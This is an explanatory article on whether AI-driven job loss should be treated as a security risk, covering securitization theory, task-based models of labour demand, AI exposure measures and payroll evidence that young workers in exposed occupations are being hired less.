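# Labour-market disruption from AI and the debate over treating it as a security risk

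## What does it mean to call AI job loss a security risk?

Artificial intelligence can now do part of the work of programmers, clerks, analysts and many other people, and economists disagree about how many jobs it will remove. There is also disagreement about whether to treat job loss as a security risk. Some politicians, officials and heads of AI companies speak of it as the same kind of danger as AI-assisted hacking. Others think that unemployment, however severe, is a matter for labour and tax policy.

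Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee, discussed both AI job losses and AI hacking in an interview at a Washington conference on 16 April 2026. According to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026), he had gone from being "interested" in AI to "hair on fire" over the job losses it would bring. He expected 30% of recent college graduates to be unemployed within two years, and he said chief executives were privately telling him of larger cuts than they would admit in public. He also described a "holy heck" moment over Mythos, a new AI model from Anthropic that he said could break into almost any of the country's most secure systems. In the remarks Semafor quotes, Warner used the word "security" only about Mythos, and he left open whether the two concerns were related.

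Claude Mythos Preview is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic announced it nine days before the interview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years and let an outsider crash any machine running it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. That same week, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting, according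 to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that a White House adviser confirmed the meeting on television. Hacking had become the AI danger for which officials had evidence as well as predictions.

Warner's description went somewhat beyond the test results. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that one version of Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* noted that the model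 the institute tested in April could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, an objection that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) took up. If the sceptics are right, Mythos was less unusual than Anthropic suggested, but AI hacking ability was spreading faster.

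### The terms

Labour-market disruption is job loss, reduced hiring, lower pay or forced changes of occupation on a scale that workers and institutions struggle to absorb. It also affects people who are not counted as unemployed, such as a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but ends up in a worse-paid job. Job security is how likely a worker is to keep a job, or to find a comparable one after losing it.

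A cyber threat is the possibility that someone will break into, damage or disable computer systems. National security is the protection of a state and its people from threats grave enough to justify special powers, money and secrecy. The second half of that definition matters most here because it concerns what a government may do about a problem as well as how large it is.

"Economic security" causes more confusion than the other terms because it has two meanings. For a household it means protection against loss of income, while for a state it means protection against economic dependence and coercion, such as having to buy oil from a hostile neighbour. A bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with software loses economic security in the first sense, but the state's economic security may be unaffected, or may even improve if the software makes the country's firms more productive.

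Floyd (2019), in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?*, describes an old mercantilist tradition that counts secure jobs, along with economic independence and productivity, as part of national security. In the 1990s the United Nations went further and promoted "human security". According to the essay *Against security*, its secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wanted "security" to cover people "in their homes, jobs and communities". In that sense of the word, AI job loss is a security matter by definition.

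In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver argued that if security means the welfare of individuals, every social problem becomes a security problem and the word no longer distinguishes some problems from others. He proposed a narrower test, under which a security problem threatens a state's sovereignty or independence in a rapid or dramatic way and leaves the state unable to manage by itself. The threat could be economic rather than military if it could overturn a political order as an invasion can.

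### How an issue becomes a security matter

Wæver developed this idea into a full theory with Buzan and de Wilde. Their book *Security* (1998) defines securitization as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how the process works. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something with a claim to survive, most often the state, is in mortal danger. The speaker has to persuade an audience, which may be the public or a political or military elite. If the audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures follow, which may include special powers or the suspension of normal rules.

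Calling an issue a security threat is only what theorists call a securitizing move until the audience agrees, and Baele and Thomson point out in *Securitization Theory* that such moves can fail. An issue can also stay indefinitely in the middle ground of ordinary politics, where parliaments debate it and governments spend money on it, as they have long done with unemployment.

Whether somebody has securitized AI job loss depends on how people talk about it and what they do, not on how many jobs will go, because the theory does not measure danger. For example, traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet governments have fought wars and set up mass surveillance only over terrorism, according to Critical Legal Thinking.

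A cyberattack on a power grid is an example of this process. Many people have described such attacks as a security threat. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, trace the language back to a 1991 report in which an American expert board warned that terrorists might soon do more harm with keyboards than with bombs. Few people would accept emergency powers just to protect a network of machines, so the claim that survival is at stake rests on everything that depends on the network. When the power fails, communications, transport and payments fail almost together, and the damage reaches the economy and the armed forces.

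American and European governments accepted the argument. President Clinton created a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, President Bush issued a national strategy for cyberspace in 2003, and NATO backed a cyber-defence centre in Estonia in 2008. Hansen and Nissenbaum treat these institutions as proof that the securitization succeeded, although none of the cascading disasters in the scenarios had happened when they wrote. Attackers later struck Ukraine's grid, in 2016. Even this case fits imperfectly, because a commission and a strategy paper hardly suspend normal politics. Floyd remarks that cyber security qualified only after scholars relaxed the standard for what counts as exceptional.

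Mass unemployment gets through fewer of the steps. Speakers such as Warner have raised it, but according to Floyd's summary of their chapter on the economy, Buzan and his co-authors listed job losses as a threat to individuals. Hansen and Nissenbaum report that Buzan and his co-authors even named unemployment as one of the insecurities that are not "real" security. A speaker who wants to present job loss as a threat to the state therefore has to explain how harm to workers would threaten it, much as the cyber experts linked the network to society. Warner had offered the beginnings of such an explanation in November 2025. He told an interviewer that graduate unemployment could reach 25% in two to three years, up from 9.3% at the time according to Fortune (2025), and that the social disruption would be unprecedented. He did not say what the disruption would do to the state.

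Most of the dispute is over the claim about survival. Firms normally fail and people normally lose their jobs in a market economy, so Buzan and his co-authors accepted the failure of a company or bank as a security issue only when it could bring down the economy itself. For states they set an even stricter condition, the loss of supplies from abroad, which Floyd considers too restrictive. Unemployment bad enough to set off an uprising would pass their test, but they would class it as a threat to the political order, with job loss as an underlying cause. Pace also matters. A rise in graduate unemployment to 30% in two years would be a severe shock, but a legislature would still have time to meet, which it would not if an attack took down the grid in an afternoon. Hansen and Nissenbaum draw a similar contrast between cyberattacks and environmental damage, which usually builds up slowly.

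Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026) reports that at the conference where Warner spoke, the head of Scale AI said there would be no employment "apocalypse" and that many firms were using AI as an excuse for layoffs. People who doubt that AI will cause heavy job losses are unlikely to accept that such losses threaten national security.

Warner's own proposals contain no exceptional measures. Two weeks after the interview, he and a Republican colleague, Ted Budd, introduced a bill that would require the Department of Labor to collect and publish data on AI use. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026) presented this as a way to guide policymakers. Public statistics from a civilian department are far from emergency powers. Warner also rejected a proposal to halt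 construction of AI data centres, calling it "idiocy". When he set out a broader AI programme in July, his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026) listed national security and American workers as separate items.

So by the theory's own standards, AI job loss as Warner presented it was still an ordinary political issue, though he had perhaps made half of a securitizing move. This could change. The 1998 book also dismissed hacking, on the grounds that it had no cascading effects on other kinds of security, but eleven years later Hansen and Nissenbaum described that judgement as out of date. They also cite Neocleous, who argued that American governments had already securitized economic hardship in the New Deal of the 1930s, with the drama and urgency the theory requires. Whether an issue counts as securitized also depends on how strictly one reads the theory's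 last step. Floyd would count any action, even a routine one, as long as the speaker justifies it by the earlier warning of a threat. A jobs programme could meet that standard if a government defended it as protection for the state.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AI job loss a "security risk" may mean that the harm is serious, that it endangers the state or public order, or that security bodies should handle it. People rarely separate these claims when discussing an attack on the power grid, because most who accept one accept all three. With job loss, someone can accept one claim and reject another, and each needs different evidence. Employment and pay records can show how serious the harm is. Whether it endangers the state depends on how joblessness has affected political order in the past, and on whether replacing workers weakens systems that a country relies on. Whether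 an intelligence agency or a defence ministry should take charge depends on what they can do about unemployment that a labour ministry cannot.

Traffic deaths are a grave harm, and governments spend heavily on preventing them, but almost nobody thinks they endanger the state or that intelligence agencies should deal with them. Someone who expects AI to put millions of people out of work can consistently take the same view of job loss.

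Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He calls lasting job displacement "dangerous" and wants policymakers to do everything they can to prevent or limit it. He also wants the government to be able to block AI models, but only over risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He deals with job loss separately, under economic and tax policy, where his remedies include wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and, if the losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support. He is less definite about danger to the state. He warns that employment crises can spread from country to country, as other economic crises do, and asks governments to coordinate their economic support. His position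 is coherent, though he has an interest in keeping the list of grounds for blocking models short, since the government could use that power against his own company's products.

A person can also believe that job loss endangers public order and still want to keep security bodies away from it. Wæver argued long before the present debate that calling an issue a security matter frames it in terms of threat and defence, gives the state the leading role, and offers those in power a way to take control of it. Somebody who expects AI unemployment to lead to riots might therefore prefer a larger unemployment fund to a larger intelligence service. Critics of the Copenhagen theorists, thinking of climate change, answer that some dangers are so severe that only the language of security will raise the resources to meet them. People who want to call AI job loss a security risk can make the same argument,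 but they need to show that the danger is that severe.

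## How does AI change the demand for workers?

How badly AI could hurt workers depends first on what employers do once software can perform part of a job. They may employ fewer people, sell more because the work has become cheaper, or give their staff new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out a widely used model of these possibilities in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019.

Their model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the owner. AI may enter the invoices in her place, which is automation, or help her do it, which is complementary use. In simple form, the demand for labour then changes like this:

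change in labour demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + new-task effect

Labour demand here means everything employers spend on pay, so it can change through wages as well as the number of jobs. Displacement is the loss of work to a machine or program, and it reduces the share of a firm's earnings that goes to workers. The productivity effect raises labour demand because the firm's costs fall, so it sells more and needs more people for the tasks AI has not taken over. The new-task effect comes from work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines.

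Suppose an accounting firm earns $10 million a year after paying its suppliers, and $6 million of that goes to its workers. The firm starts using AI to process invoices, and the workers' share falls from 60% to 50%. If lower fees attract enough customers to raise earnings to $11 million, total pay is $5.5 million, about 8% less than before. Earnings would have to reach $12 million for growth alone to bring pay back to $6 million. But if earnings are $11 million and clients also start paying for people to check AI-written accounts, raising the workers' share to 55%, total pay is just over $6 million.

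Automation can reduce the demand for labour even while it makes a firm more productive. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker goes up, but the shop has three fewer jobs.

New tasks have made up for much of the displacement in the past. According to Tawil, three-fifths of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had emerged since 1940. But new tasks may come too slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks, and weaker productivity growth. Unlike a kiosk, a capable enough AI model might also do the new tasks, as economic models of full automation assume.

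### Will customers buy more?

The productivity effect depends heavily on how much more customers buy at a lower price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand (ε), which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Say AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output to a fraction a of what it was. Assume also that labour is the firm's only cost, that AI is free, and that the price falls in step with costs. The new price is then a times the old one, and sales change by the factor a^(−ε). Since each unit takes only a times as much labour, employment changes by the factor

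a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε)

If AI cuts the time per page by 30% at a translation agency with 100 translators, then a = 0.7, and the number of translators the agency needs depends on ε. If ε is 0.5, sales rise by about 20% and the agency needs only 84 translators. If ε is 1, sales rise by 43% and all 100 keep their jobs. If ε is 1.5, sales rise by 71% and the agency needs about 120.

All three assumptions make the result look better for the translators than it probably would be. The table shows how many translators the agency needs if each assumption fails on its own.

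| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 84 | 100 | 120 |
| Labour is only half of costs | 76 | 82 | 89 |
| AI costs a third of what it saves | 78 | 88 | 98 |
| The price does not fall | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Most firms pay for rent and equipment as well as labour. If wages are half of the agency's costs, a 30% saving on labour lowers the price by only 15%, and ε would have to be about 2.2 to keep employment steady. An agency with few competitors may not lower its price at all. It then keeps the saving as profit and needs 30 fewer translators. The owners will spend or invest that profit, which may create jobs in other businesses. The formula covers a single market, so it leaves out those jobs. It also leaves out new tasks.

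A 30% cut in labour is also a larger gain than most workplace experiments have found, since it means 43% more output per hour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual gain at 15–30% in real work settings and 20–60% in controlled studies. With gains of 15–30% across a whole job and an elasticity of 0.5, the agency would need about 7 to 12 fewer translators. The actual gain may be smaller, because these studies measured particular tasks that may be only part of a job, or larger, because they tested older models than firms can buy now.

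The elasticity of demand can change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that textiles, steel and car-making all added workers for many decades while their productivity rose very fast. An earlier version, *AI and Jobs* (2018), explains the later decline in jobs by demand shifting from highly elastic to inelastic. For example, when shirts become cheap, people who own only one will buy several more, but they will stop once their wardrobes are full. It is hard to say where today's office work stands on this path. Businesses might want far more software than they can now afford, while a household needs only one tax return a year however little it costs.

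Growth in an industry does not protect everyone in it. Hand-weavers' wages and employment fell sharply in the early nineteenth century after the mechanical loom spread, which Tawil cites as an example of what happens when demand is relatively fixed. That is hard to reconcile with Bessen's finding that demand for cloth was at first highly elastic. A better explanation may be that the new jobs went to other people, who worked the machines. A country can therefore have a lot of labour-market disruption while total employment rises.

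### How researchers measure exposure

Researchers estimate which jobs AI could affect by measuring AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a database of American jobs. Human raters and the model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. In the main measure, a task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

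*GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* in 2024, found that AI's potential effect on jobs depends heavily on the software built around it. With simple chat interfaces alone, 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected. Including software that developers had built or seemed likely to build raised the share to just over 46%.

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they had to judge work they had never done. Barbers received a fairly high exposure score. The 50% threshold was "somewhat arbitrary", and if jobs do not break down into separate tasks, most of the analysis fails. Most importantly for the debate about job loss, the scores do not distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help workers do.

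Tawil describes such estimates as an upper bound on what AI could automate. The bound holds only for the technology the raters had in mind, which was GPT-3.5-generation models and the tools companies might build on them. Later models can do tasks the raters scored at zero.

The other approach is to record what people use AI for. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its model Claude to the tasks in O\*NET and sorts the conversations into automation and "augmentation", its word for complementary use. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counted a conversation as automated if the user handed over a task with little or no further input, for example by asking Claude to translate a document.

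In March 2026 Anthropic combined the two approaches in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that complements the worker gets half. An occupation's score also depends on how much time its workers spend on each task. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical ratings covered 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

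Law and habit explain part of the gap between what AI could speed up and what people use it for. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed to AI. Anthropic agreed that a model could speed up the task, but had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Laws and habits can change, so a low observed score may only mean that adoption has not happened yet.

Observed exposure is weakly related to projected job growth, while the theoretical ratings alone show no relationship. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure in an occupation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. However, the measure draws on the customers of a single company, whose product is especially popular with programmers, so it leaves out people who do the same work with ChatGPT. Using AI for a task also doesn't mean the AI did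 it successfully. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and that the ranking of exposed jobs changed after adjusting for success.

Whether AI automates work or complements it does not determine what happens to employment. A translator who works through every page with AI is using it as a complement. If she finishes in 30% less time and demand for translation is inelastic, her agency will need fewer translators.

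### What "60% of jobs exposed" means

The exposure estimate that politicians and journalists are most likely to have seen comes from International Monetary Fund staff. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and almost 40% worldwide are exposed to AI. The 60% is the share of jobs that AI could affect, not a forecast of the share that will disappear.

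In advanced economies, 27% of jobs are in occupations where Cazzaniga and colleagues expect AI mainly to help workers. Judges are an example. AI can analyse legal texts very well, but few societies would let it hand down rulings unsupervised, so it would probably make judges more productive rather than replace them. Another 33% of jobs are in occupations such as clerical work and telemarketing, where workers have less protection from replacement.

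Even the 33% is not a forecast. Cazzaniga and colleagues classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median, and they drew the line between high and low protection in the same way. About half of occupations will therefore always count as highly exposed, however capable AI is. The figure reaches 60% in rich countries mainly because more people there do office and professional work. The calculation also holds the size of each industry and the content of each job fixed, and it ignores how quickly firms adopt AI and whether customers buy more. Bengio and colleagues repeat the 60% figure but add that the effect on jobs will depend on how AI develops, how fast firms and workers adopt it, and how institutions respond.

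An earlier estimate of the same kind suggests that exposure should not be read as a prediction of job losses. Anthropic notes that a prominent study once identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. The study may have been right that firms could move the work abroad, even though most firms had not done so.

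### Why entry-level workers may be hit first

Exposure scores apply to whole occupations, so a programmer in her first month gets the same score as one with twenty years' experience, though AI may affect them very differently. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, distinguish codified knowledge, which is written down and can be taught in a classroom, from tacit knowledge, which comes with experience. Language models learn largely from text, so they should be strongest where the knowledge is codified. For example, a new law graduate and a model can both check a draft contract against the rules, but a senior partner also knows which clause a particular client will refuse to sign, which probably nobody has written down.

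Entry-level workers, aged 22 to 25 in most studies, have had little time to build tacit knowledge. Firms have also tended to give them work that follows a set process and is easy for a superior to check, which makes it easy to pass to AI. Senior workers may become more valuable if AI lets them handle more cases.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll data show young workers falling behind in exposed occupations, found that employment of young people fell in work that relies on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced people grew faster in work that relies on tacit knowledge. They call this evidence suggestive. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June 2026 index, the share of their own work that respondents thought AI could do was about 10 percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years' experience than among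 those in their first year. Respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of context when asked what AI would never be able to do. People may overrate what is special about their own work, but beginners had the same temptation and still gave higher figures.

Experience does not guarantee good pay, however. According to research cited by Bengio and colleagues, automating the easier tasks in a job raises the skill it requires, so wages rise and fewer people enter it. Automating the expert tasks opens the job to more people and lowers its pay. Senior staff may therefore keep their jobs but earn less if AI acquires more of their knowledge.

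Cazzaniga and colleagues expected in 2024 that older workers might be more vulnerable because they find it harder to retrain, move or get another job. This and the argument about tacit knowledge could both be true, since older workers may be less likely to lose their jobs but suffer more if they do.

Starting with the young also lets firms shrink without dismissing anyone. If the translation agency needs 84 people instead of 100, and 15 leave in a typical year, it can reach that number in just over a year by not replacing them. It avoids severance pay and bad publicity, keeps the people who know its clients, and can start hiring again if the AI works less well than expected. Something similar happened in earlier waves of automation. American research that Cazzaniga and colleagues cite found that routine jobs declined mostly because fewer people moved into them from unemployment or from outside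 the labour force.

Job loss of this kind is hard to see because nobody announces a layoff and unemployment figures may miss much of it. Anthropic points out that many young people looking for their first job have no previous occupation listed in the main US labour survey, so researchers cannot link them to an occupation exposed to AI. Some may stop looking for work and drop out of the unemployment figures.

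Cutting junior posts could also leave firms short of senior staff later, because people acquire tacit knowledge partly by doing junior work. A firm can avoid the cost of training by hiring experienced people from its competitors, but not if they have stopped training people too.

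## Are young workers losing out in jobs that AI can do?

Young Americans have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, at least in the firms whose payrolls economists can follow month by month, but it is much less certain that AI is the reason. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a payroll study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised a year later with more data. The title refers to the birds that miners used to detect gas, because young workers may feel the effects of AI first.

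The records come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, whose clients employ over 26 million people. The August 2026 version follows one fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so employment doesn't appear to rise or fall when ADP gains or loses a client. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, then compared how employment had changed in each fifth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

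The study finds no widespread job loss. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has grown steadily since the study first came out.

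The fourth fact is that the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers left exposed jobs more often. Departures became rarer in both the most and least exposed jobs, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed.

Fifth, the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to score occupations on automation and on complementary use. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation in an occupation's automation score, and the effect shrank with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment.

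The last fact is that base pay has hardly changed in response. However, ADP's base-pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed to AI.

### Where the 19% comes from

The 19% does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed occupations, there were now 89. If those occupations had grown like the others, there would have been 110. The shortfall is therefore

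1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may result from losses in the more exposed ones. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer becomes a home health aide instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, so the calculation counts her twice.

Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by much less, 1.9%. The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 57% of the age group's jobs at the start, so an 11% fall there removed about 6% of all its jobs, and growth in other occupations replaced about two-thirds of those. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11% at ages 35 to 40.

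The headline figure in earlier versions of the study was 13%, with data to July 2025, and then 16% in the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues released that November. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 19%, because they came from a regression that compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month, so a company that cut staff across the board would not count as evidence about AI. The 19% figure is not adjusted in this way. Without the adjustment, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

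Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. But the within-firm result has also become weaker since they improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing job codes. Under the sample rules of August 2025, the fall in the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, less than half of what they first reported, and could easily be chance. In the second most exposed fifth it is about 12%, which is unlikely to be chance. Looser sample rules give 7% and 11%, respectively. Young workers in exposed jobs still fare worse within the same firm, but the size of the effect depends a lot on how researchers handle the data.

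The gap has not closed since June. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, updates the main results every month. Its October 2026 release shows that the decline has deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. Young women are more exposed than young men because of the work they do. About 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men.

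### Interest rates and the pandemic

Many other things happened to the job market at about the time ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after the rate increases began but before ChatGPT was released.

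Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, date the start of the decline to early 2022. People who graduated between 2021 and 2023 were less likely than earlier graduates to enter highly exposed jobs and took longer to find a first job, but these differences also appeared before ChatGPT. They also cite research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If AI were replacing beginners first, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen faster.

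Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the interest-rate objection fairly well. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to rates than others, because high rates hurt trades such as construction, which AI hardly affects. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. The sensitivity estimates date from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

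They explain the earlier decline by pointing to the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones surged in 2020 to about 13 percentage points above its usual level. By November 2022 that gain was gone. A mere correction after a boom should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by about 17 points more. So Frank and colleagues could be right that the decline began without AI, and AI may still have prolonged it.

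Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to critics in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They reported that when they control for everything that affects a firm as a whole, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and they accept that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits the AI explanation better than an earlier one, since the models of 2022 could do little of this work and few firms used them.

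### Remote work and education

The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI. People learn less from colleagues when they work from home, which makes beginners less worth hiring, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online professional profiles and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP records, the link with AI became stronger and remote work no longer predicted less junior hiring. The two studies cover different workers and define "junior" differently, by age in the ADP analysis and by the seniority of the post in Lambert and Schindler's, so it is hard to say which result to believe.

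Adjusting for education changes the gap most. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar 2026), presented to the California Senate in July, shows how the gap changes after adjusting for each rival explanation. The table gives its results, with data to April 2026, next to the equivalent figures from the August paper, with data to June. Each figure is employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the least exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the most exposed fifth, in percentage points.

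| Adjustment | To April 2026 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 19 | 18 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 | 17 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 16 | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 10 | 9 |
| Combined | 9 | 8 |

The 19 in the first row matches the headline figure only by coincidence, because the headline compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three. The combined figure for June includes every adjustment except the one for whether people can do the job from home. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19 points slower growth to 3 points faster, so there may be no gap after these adjustments.

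Whether to adjust for education depends on why it matters. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because the pandemic disrupted their studies. In that case the smaller figure is better. But if AI is strongest in codified knowledge, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect being measured, just as adjusting for tar in the lungs would remove some of smoking's effect on cancer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 points (with the adjustment) and 18 points (without it) as the two ends of a range.

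Education and exposure are very hard to separate in the payroll records, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But even among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, and the difference extends to workers aged up to 30. This is good evidence that education is not the whole explanation. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, however, young people's employment declined overall and exposure made little difference, which looks more like a general problem for graduates.

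### The weaker pattern in national surveys

Compared with the American economy, the ADP sample has too many large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and it misses jobs at new companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the government survey, a gap that could be due to chance.

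The gap in professional services, information and finance is similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. But in education, health and public administration, exposed young workers are 7 points behind in the ADP records and about 25 points ahead in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explains some of this difference, but even the unweighted survey has an overall gap of only about 5 points. Young people whom banks and software firms no longer hire may be doing similar office work for hospitals and local governments. If so, the ADP figures exaggerate what has happened to young workers as a whole.

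*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 paper by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also found a faint version of the pattern in national data. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey covers only around 100,000 people, so Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into thirds by AI exposure and averaged the results over twelve months. For workers aged 20 to 24, the share of employment in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labour force, so even if every missing job had left somebody unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

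The survey follows people from month to month, so Atkinson and Yamco could also see how the decline came about. The difference was among people entering the labour force, fewer of whom went straight into an exposed job. Young people in exposed occupations were not losing their jobs more often, and unemployed people who had last worked in those occupations found new jobs about as readily as anyone else. This pattern agrees with the ADP finding about hiring, and Atkinson and Yamco say it does not look like an ordinary downturn. They add the same warning about education.

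Warner predicted that unemployment among recent graduates would reach 30% within two years. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026 because that year's graduates might be the first to face widespread AI use at work. Recent graduates' unemployment is usually about two points higher in summer, when new graduates look for jobs, than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared June to August with the same months in the previous four years.

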